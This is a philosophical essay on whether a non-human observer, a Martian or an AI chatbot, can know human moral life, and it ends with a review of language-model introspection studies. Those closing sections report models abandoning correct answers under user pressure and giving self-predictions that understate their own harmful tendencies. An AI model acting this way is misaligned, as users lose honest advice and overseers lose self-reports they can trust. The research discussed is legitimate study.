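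This doesn't mean that the investigator has missed a fact. A spectator at a chess match may see as clearly as the player that the rook should move, but he doesn't move it, because it isn't his game.

### An entry in a Martian notebook

The investigator sees Marta through the telescope, pouring water over some plants behind somebody else's house. To recognize this as keeping a promise, he needs to have heard her conversation with Jonas the week before, so we can suppose he also has a microphone and knows English well. He will also have seen plenty of fraud and several wars. Thompson says in a note that the bloody course of human history doesn't refute the claim that justice belongs to human practical understanding. But the investigator still needs a reason to write "Humans keep their promises" rather than "Humans keep their promises when somebody is looking".

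On the simplest view, the observer's entry records exactly what Marta knows, though he reached it by another route. Ometto describes how philosophers such as Müller, who take up Thompson's suggestion about moral knowledge, can develop this view. Martian anthropologists explain why Marta is keeping her promise by what human beings do in general. They fit her action into a system of statements about the species, while she fits it into her own reasoning about what to do.

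One person can sometimes know the same fact in both ways. Debus points out that if I lift my arm in front of a mirror, I know immediately that I am lifting it, and I can also see that I am. If the investigator knows by observation what Marta knows immediately, his knowledge doesn't have to be derivative, incomplete or unreliable. He might even be more reliable than Marta, since he has no interest in thinking well of human beings. He would lack only the knowledge that consists in settling what to do.

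In the kitchen, we can easily check that the man and the onlooker know the same thing, because there is one man, one camera and one staircase. We have no such check for promises, and the investigator probably could not write the entry unaided. Thompson thinks we have only our own basic judgments to rely on in deciding what is sound in a human being, and the investigator's judgments are Martian. If he relies on them, he may describe a good Martian instead of a good human. He might, for example, admire revenge and list forgiveness as a human defect. Without such judgments, he can record what people do but will struggle to separate the sound from the defective.

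An observer who is not human can still reason, as Anscombe did, about why human beings need promises. He would have much less to reason from in the case of revenge or ambition, and would probably have to ask which of their habits people defend and which they are ashamed of. So the view that he independently knows the same facts as human beings do is safe for hunger, plausible for promises, and doubtful for much of the rest of morality.

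### Facts that depend on people's knowing them

Ometto also considers the view that human beings generally keep their promises because they know, practically, that it is good to do so. On this view, the fact the Martian discovers would not exist if human beings did not already know it, so his knowledge is derivative even if he never asks them anything.

Anscombe's example of marriage shows how a fact can depend on knowledge in this way. As Conant and Rödl (2014) explain it in *The Second Person*, two people can't marry each other without understanding that they are doing so. We can't split the marrying into something the couple do, such as exchanging rings and saying certain words, and the thought that they are doing it. Whatever we choose as the thing they do, someone could do it, and think she was doing it, without thinking that she was marrying anyone, as actors do on stage. So the investigator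 can't pick out weddings by the rings and the words, and has to find out what the couple take themselves to be doing.

This makes his knowledge depend on theirs, but it doesn't make theirs better. Suppose the bride believes that her first husband drowned, but the investigator can see him alive on an island through the telescope. If the law allows only one husband at a time, the investigator knows that the couple are not marrying, although they think they are.

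The investigator relies on people's own understanding of promises only to record that they live by them. That understanding doesn't make promising good for them. If human beings need to be able to trust one another's word, he can discover this need in much the same way as their need for vitamin C, perhaps before they do.

### Does an onlooker have to share the life?

So far the investigator has been able to see what people are doing once he can hear them. Ometto ends his essay by asking whether he really could. Thompson treats the onlooker in the kitchen as a pure observer because she isn't taking a camera anywhere herself. But she is human, and she too puts things away and goes upstairs. Ometto suggests that she may be able to know what the man is doing only because they both take part in "the shared activity of self-conscious human living". If so, the kitchen is a poor model for the position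 of the investigator, who doesn't take part, and there might be no single fact that both he and Marta know.

Ometto offers this as a speculation, but one can build an argument for it from Rödl's work. When Rödl's chimpanzee grasps its strawberry, we can see the whole animal act without being chimpanzees ourselves. We can also explain why it grasps the strawberry without supposing that it could give the explanation itself. Marta's action is different, on Rödl's account, because her promise explains why she waters the tomatoes only through her own understanding of it as a reason. To explain what she is doing, an observer must therefore grasp how a promise can be a reason to water tomatoes. A Martian who couldn't grasp this might still learn that people who make certain sounds one week tend to carry water the next, much as someone with no sense of humour might learn to predict which remarks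 make people laugh.

But we can grasp a reason without sharing it. Marta can see why a monk fasts even if she doesn't believe in God, and why a duellist fires back even if she thinks duelling is stupid. To see this, she seems to need the ability to act for reasons herself, and the investigator has that ability too. He looks through the telescope to fill his notebook, and he crosses out entries that he finds are wrong. He leads a self-conscious life, and Ometto gives no reason why that life would have to be human.

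How much of Marta's life the observer can follow may depend on which reasons he can recognize. If he belongs to a Humean species, and reasons only about how to get what he wants, he will understand why Marta fills the watering can. But when she carries it into Jonas's garden, he will assume that Jonas is paying her, so his notebook will be incomplete here and probably wrong.

Rödl would not accept the distinction between a self-conscious life and a human one. In a note to *Intentional Transaction* (2014), he rejects Thompson's assumption that the concept of a rational agent is distinct from that of a human being. If humanity is not one kind of rational agent among others, then a Martian who really understood what Marta was doing would already share her life in the sense that matters to Rödl.

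Rödl's view is therefore less discouraging to the investigator than it first appears, because it implies that an intelligent observer who understands other people's reasons was never an outsider. Rödl and Thompson would still disagree about whether Marta's principles bind him, but they could agree that he knows what she is doing.

### Could a Martian learn to be human?

Thompson compares a life form to a language, and people sometimes begin by studying a language from outside and end up speaking it. A field linguist makes the same types of judgment about speakers as the reef expert makes about jellies. She classes people as speakers of a certain language and works out what its words mean. She can then say what one person is telling another and, if she knows enough about the subject, whether it is true. Thompson remarks that part of the linguist's task is to put into words what her informants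 already know as competent speakers.

A linguist's knowledge of a foreign language is derivative, because what counts as correct depends on how its speakers use it. But she often knows more about the language than they can tell her. English speakers say "a big red house" and not "a red big house", but few of them could state the rule. A non-human investigator might be in the same position with a human like Marta. She can tell a promise from a prediction without thinking about it, and he might be the first to write down how people do this.

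The linguist can also learn to speak the language. At first she builds sentences from her notes, but later she stops needing them, and eventually she hears a mistake before she has worked out which rule it breaks. She counts as a speaker whatever her ancestry. If a life form is like a language, perhaps the investigator could move in next door to Marta, learn to live as people do, and become a human being.

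Thompson can't allow this, because he uses "human" for a particular product of evolution on this planet. His comparison doesn't commit him to it either. He says that a life form is like "a language that physical matter can speak", though he jokes that this pushes the comparison off a cliff. The speaker corresponds to matter, not to an animal. A woman exists before she learns English and could have learned Finnish instead, but no animal first existed and then became a jellyfish. Only matter can pass from one life form to another, as the water in Jonas's tomatoes does when he eats them.

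Still, people have to learn much of what they do, and a newcomer may be able to learn it too. Suppose the Martian next door learns to make promises and keep them. When he waters Jonas's tomatoes, he knows what he is doing without consulting the notebook, and if asked why, he can say that he promised. He then has an agent's knowledge of a human practice, although his body is still Martian.

The Martian may not understand at first why promising matters so much. If Martians can read one another's intentions, they have less need for promises, and he may think of human promises as a charming formality. Once he has a garden on Earth and wants to spend a month on Mars, he will depend on promises as Jonas does. He will then know from his own experience, as Marta does, what they are good for.

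### From watching people to talking to them

The Martian could only think about Marta when he was at the telescope, but now that they are neighbours, they can talk to each other. Conant and Rödl distinguish three perspectives on activities that involve thought. In the first-person perspective, an agent's thought about what she is doing is part of the activity itself. In the third-person perspective, an observer's thought is separate from the activity he observes. The second-person perspective is that of people who address each other, and it always has two sides, because Marta can't ask a question or make a reproach without addressing someone.

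This perspective matters especially for promises. When Marta told Jonas that she would water his tomatoes, the investigator, listening through his microphone, could take her words as evidence of what she would do, as he might take a dark cloud as evidence of rain. Jonas could believe *her*, and Anscombe held that believing someone is different from believing something. If Marta forgets and the tomatoes die, she has let down Jonas but not the investigator, who has made a bad forecast.

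Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, calls the norms of justice "bipolar" because they relate one person to another. He begins with a passage in which Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz analyses "Paris is the lover of Helen" as meaning that Paris loves, and by that very fact Helen is loved. Similarly, Marta owes Jonas something, and by that very fact he has a claim on her. The investigator can record both sides of this. That he has no claim on Marta himself leaves no gap in his knowledge, just as I can know exactly who inherited a house without having inherited it.

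The investigator will have difficulty, though, if he tries to describe the understanding between Marta and Jonas as a series of separate thoughts. Marta means to help, Jonas knows that she means to, she knows that he knows, and so on. Conant and Rödl report Thompson's objection that, however many thoughts such an account includes, we can still ask whether the other person knows about all of them. Marta and Jonas don't need the series, because each thinks of the other as "you". The investigator can describe them this way too if he knows what it is to think of someone as "you", which he could have learned on Mars.

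Rödl makes the stronger claim that Marta knows Jonas the same way she knows herself. As Bruno explains, Rödl argued in 2007 that when Marta thinks "I'm helping you" and Jonas thinks "You're helping me", they think one thought. We likewise express one thought when we say "today" on Monday and "yesterday" on Tuesday. On this view, Marta knows Jonas as a subject like her, who belongs to the same order of reason and the same form of life, in addressing him rather than by observing him.

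Longuenesse objects that Rödl had defined self-knowledge as knowing something by being it, so Marta can't know Jonas in this way, because she is not Jonas. In *Intentional Transaction*, Rödl sums up his earlier reasoning by saying that when Marta thinks of herself under a universal, such as being an agent, she thinks of the possibility of others who fall under it. This may explain how she gets the idea of someone else like her, but she can't know from it that the figure at the gate is such a person.

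Rödl thinks that recognizing someone as a partner is already part of dealing with him as one, so we don't first have to discover that he is a partner. In a passage that Bruno quotes, Rödl says that "nothing shows me this". He adds that nobody can be conscious of this basic thought of "I" and "you" from outside it.

This is a good description of how Marta deals with Jonas, whom she has never had to test for signs of thought. It fits less well when the Martian moves in. He makes a noise over the fence, and she can't tell whether he is greeting her or clearing his throat. She says hello and he repeats it, but a parrot could do that. She finds out by asking him questions and noticing whether his replies answer them. So even if talking to someone isn't a way of observing him, we may need to observe him to find out whether we can talk to him. People now face this question about AI systems.

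Once the Martian and Marta can talk, he can also learn about human life by asking her what she is doing when he can't make it out. Conant and Rödl point out that Anscombe's account of action starts from the question "What are you doing?", which one person asks another. Marta can answer it without observing herself, and if he believes her, he learns from her what she knows as an agent. She can ask him the same question when she finds him in Jonas's garden with a watering can.

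## Is an AI system such an observer?

Marta asks a chatbot whether she really has to water Jonas's tomatoes, since she is tired and he would probably never find out. It replies that she should, because she promised and he is relying on her. The Martian could have given her the same advice from his notebook, or her sister from her own experience of promises. Is the chatbot more like the Martian or her sister?

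Chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to reply as a helpful assistant. Neither Thompson in *Apprehending Human Form* nor Rödl in *Non-Natural Goodness* discusses such systems, so we have to infer what their views imply. The answer depends on whether the system thinks at all and, if so, whether it thinks about what to do.

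### A reply without a thinker

If the system doesn't think, it knows nothing about promises and is no more an observer than the Martian's notebook is. Marta can still learn from its reply, as she might from an encyclopedia, because people who understood promises wrote much of the text it learned from. But the reply may be one that nobody has written before. We trust a calculator's answer to a sum nobody has done before because its makers understood addition, but nobody built the chatbot by working out what promises require. It picked up patterns in what people had written, including people like Felix. Marta should therefore trust the reply only as far as she has reason to think that the training favoured good advice over bad.

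In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks whether a chatbot's outputs are intentional actions. A person who answers a question usually wants to help and believes that her words express what the asker wants to know. If a human being had written a chatbot's reply, we would assume the same about her.

The right kind of answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" does not establish that an AI system acts for reasons. If Marta asks the chatbot why it told her to go, it may answer that it wanted to help her keep her word. This is the right kind of answer, but a system that had learned how people answer such questions could give it without wanting anything. Anscombe could rely on people's answers because nobody doubted that they acted for reasons.

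### A life form of its own

Suppose the system does think. If thought is a phenomenon of life, as Thompson holds, the system would have a life form, but not the human one, which evolved on Earth. It would be like a Martian who had grown up on human literature. In its thoughts, "the life form I bear" would refer to its own form. If it thought that one should keep one's promises, "one" would cover beings of that form, and its basic judgments about reasons would show at best what was sound in those beings. Its knowledge of Marta would be an observer's.

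It is hard to say what this form would be, or whether it would belong to a file of numbers, to each of the many copies running at once, or to the assistant character that Marta talks to. Thompson says in a note that we know of no way for a life form to exist in nature without some kind of reproduction, though he leaves room for other possibilities. Companies copy their models, but publishers also copy books, and we don't count that as the books reproducing. On Rödl's account, the organs of a living thing keep one another going. A data centre doesn't meet this condition, because engineers have to keep it going from outside. On either account, current systems don't look alive, and if Thompson's premise is right, they don't think.

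The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* denies that the AI we are now building will be a conscious person, but asks whether it might soon be complex enough to count as alive. If so, there might be right and wrong ways to respond to it, as there arguably are with forests and ant colonies. But for Thompson, complexity would not be enough to make something alive. A storm is complex, but no part of it can be defective in the way a tentacle can.

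Much therefore depends on Thompson's premise that thought is a phenomenon of life, which he asserts more than he defends. His own comparison with long division suggests an alternative. Someone must be trained in a practice before she can do long division, but she doesn't need a particular life form. Perhaps thinking also needs a background practice, such as speaking a language and giving reasons, and a machine could enter it through training. Thompson could reply that only living things have ever taken part in such practices, but this doesn't show that only living things could.

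If the premise is false, a system might think without having a life form. In its thoughts, the phrase "the life form I bear" would then refer to nothing. It would have no life form of its own to know from within, though it could still study ours.

### No room outside

Rödl's argument has a different result if the system thinks about what to do, because he holds that anyone who does so belongs to the humanity she thinks of, which is not one kind among others. So a system that thought "one must keep one's promises" as a thought about what to do would not be observing human life from outside. It would be one of those Marta means by "everyone", and it could make Jonas a promise and wrong him by breaking it. If it only described how people benefit from promises, its description would have the same form as a description of leafcutter ants, and it would not be thinking practically. Marta can't tell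 from the words on her screen which it is doing, because the same sentence can express either thought.

This probably doesn't let machines count as human on Rödl's account. He holds that human life is no more separate from our animal life than the soul is from the body, and a language model has no animal life for practical thought to transform. Rödl doesn't draw the conclusion himself, but he could reasonably say that a machine can't think practically, rather than that it could be human.

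Groff and Symons (2023) use Aristotle's *phronimos*, the person of practical wisdom, to test what moral capacities machines could have. They point out that different moral theories presuppose agents with different capacities. A program that added up benefits and harms might do everything one theory requires of an agent. But a practically wise person has to see what matters in a situation and act well because she sees it. Good advice about the tomatoes doesn't show this wisdom, since someone could give it without caring whether Marta kept her word.

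### Diaries instead of a telescope

The Martian began with a telescope and a microphone, whereas a language model learns from letters, apologies, novels and quarrels. Much of this text is in the first person, such as "I promised, so I went" or "I'm ashamed that I didn't". The Martian had to use Martian judgments to separate sound human habits from defective ones, but the text removes this difficulty, which was one of the observer's main ones, because it is full of people making the distinction themselves. A system that could understand the text might know much more about human life than the Martian did, although its knowledge would be even more derivative.

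However, reading first-person statements doesn't give the reader first-person knowledge. If Jonas writes "I'm hungry" in a letter, Marta learns that Jonas is hungry. A language model trained on a million such letters can produce the same sentence, and then Thompson's argument that hunger has a place in "the life form I bear". But the argument would start from a false premise, because the model isn't hungry. It can learn about human hunger only from what people say, as Marta learns about Jonas's.

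This background also makes it hard to interpret what models say about themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the training text includes many examples of people examining their own minds, which gives models a "playbook" for sounding introspective whether or not they are. Some of what they say may therefore be imitation. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their own processing that he could check. Afterwards they made fewer claims that would be true only of a being with a human body, though he hadn't trained them to stop making such claims.

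We might compare training to upbringing. In the first phase, a model only predicts text and never faces the consequences of its output. It is like a child who overhears every conversation in the house but is never spoken to. In the later phase, the model learns from examples of good replies or from people's preferences between replies. This is more like upbringing because it involves correction.

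In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how this later training affects a model's uncertainty about the next word. After the training, Llama-3.1-70B was much less uncertain when reading its own answers to 20 prompts than when reading answers by four other models. Before the training, it had shown almost no such difference. Across the models they studied, uncertainty was three to four times lower on a model's own output than on other text. They interpret this as a shift from simulating many characters to acting as one of them.

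A trained model may therefore have something like a speaker's place in a conversation. But the child whom Moll and Kern describe learns from someone she takes to be a more mature being of her own kind. The people who train an assistant are not more mature assistants. They are more like guide dog trainers, who teach a dog to do what blind people need rather than what dogs do. Such training could make the system's advice about promises very reliable without making the system a promise-keeper.

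### "Did you mean to say that?"

Even an outsider to human life might know itself from within, as a Martian presumably does. Several recent experiments test whether language models can do this. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses Thompson's own example, a person's knowledge that she is hungry, to explain what such tests look for. It discusses a finding by Comsa and Shanahan that a model could correctly report its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, a guess that anyone who read the sentence could have made.

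Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, ran an experiment with a question close to Anscombe's "Why?" He gave a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Then he asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, much as the man leaning on the button says he didn't know he was ringing the bell.

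Lindsey then inserted the pattern of internal activity that represents bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the replaced answer. In tests with 50 pairs of sentences and words, this made Claude Opus 4.1, the most capable model he tested, disown the word less often. Sometimes it made up a reason for having said it. Inserting the pattern after the answer had no such effect, so whether the model disowns the word seems to depend partly on a record of what it was about to say.

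Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it. Then they altered its stored record of the question to match the words they had written. In four of the five subject areas they tested, the probability that the model would report the interference fell from at least 56 per cent to below 1 per cent.

These models resemble the shopper in Anscombe's example in that they reject the word and keep the plan when the two don't match. But they seem to discover the mismatch by comparing the two afterwards, as the detective might, whereas the man with the camera knows where he is going without comparing his steps with a plan. The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" also doesn't make the word its own, because Lindsey put it there. People make mistakes of this kind too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)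 mentions classic experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the causes. So the model's errors don't rule out practical knowledge, but its successes are not clear cases of it either.

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no insertion, none of the standard Claude models reported a thought.

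Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models in such tests might notice only that something was odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a topic, but nobody interfered with its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an inserted thought in these trials too, and neither could reliably tell interference through the prompt from interference with its internal activity. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model, because outsiders have no access to its internal activity.

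*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while altering a model's internal state. It identified components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. This supports the view that the state causes the report. But smoke also causes a smoke alarm to sound, and nobody thinks the alarm knows there is a fire. Singh and colleagues make the same point with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold.

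Geiping avoids some of these difficulties by asking only about facts he can check. Many language models contain alternative parts, called experts, and send each piece of text to a few of them. He trained models to report which expert had ranked highest for a given word. A model with 256 experts in each layer learned to do this with some accuracy, while a random guess would be right once in 256 times. But he requires the reported state to exist independently of the report, as the position of an arm does. The model's knowledge is therefore more like a person's knowledge of a muscle spasm than a woman's knowledge that she is ringing a bell to call her children.

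Practical knowledge should also affect what someone later does. If Marta answers the question "Will you tell him the truth?" by deciding to tell him, we expect her to do it, even though her answer isn't a forecast. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what 12 models said they would do with what they did in nine evaluations, which covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The table shows how well different answers predicted which situations would bring out more of the behaviour in a given model. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation.

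| What the researchers used as a prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

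The models' answers seem to reflect some knowledge of AI assistants but little knowledge of the particular model answering. Newer and larger models, such as GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. Their answers were poor forecasts, and don't look like decisions that settled what the models would do either.

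Other findings are more favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour. It did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that was trained on insecure code, but not on describing it, and could still state that the code it wrote was insecure. However, when Song and colleagues asked models which sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

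Even perfect results in these experiments would not show that a model knew human life from within. It would know facts about itself and perhaps, if Thompson is right, about its own life form. It would still have to read about human beings or observe them to learn that they get hungry. Conversely, a model that knows little about itself might be an excellent observer of human beings, just as a novelist can understand her neighbours while deceiving herself.

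### What Marta has to supply

The chatbot can be right about Marta's promise to water the tomatoes whether or not it thinks, and without ever having depended on a promise itself. It can draw on the large literature about what promises are for and when they lapse to tell her that being tired doesn't release her, though a broken leg might. It can suggest that she phone Jonas and ask him to release her, or find another neighbour to do the watering. If she has told it how angry she was when a friend let her down, it can point out, as Socrates might have, that she is making an exception for herself.

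Of the four complaints about an observer's knowledge, unreliability may matter most to Marta. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes abandoned a correct answer under pressure from a user, although it had predicted that it never would. If Marta replies that she is exhausted and that Jonas won't mind, a system with this tendency may start to agree with her. Asking it whether it is just being agreeable won't help much. She would do better to ask again in a new conversation, without showing which answer she hopes for.

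She also has to tell the chatbot what she said to Jonas and what he understood by it, because it has only her account. Once it reminds her of the promise, she can see for herself why she should go, as a pupil can check a sum without relying on her teacher's word. If she waters the tomatoes only because the chatbot told her to, Jonas gets what he needed, but she is following instructions rather than acting on her promise to him.

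A harder question for Marta might be whether she is still bound by a promise to her mother, now dead, never to sell the family house. The chatbot can set out what people have said on both sides. But if it recommends one answer, she can't assume that the recommendation rests on a sound understanding of human life. It may reflect how a company trained the system or, if Thompson is right and the system thinks, what makes sense to a different kind of being. She has to examine its reasons and use her own judgment, which may also be mistaken.

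Even when the advice is good, Marta still has to get up from the sofa. If the chatbot wrongly tells her she can stay there and the tomatoes die, Jonas will expect an apology from her.
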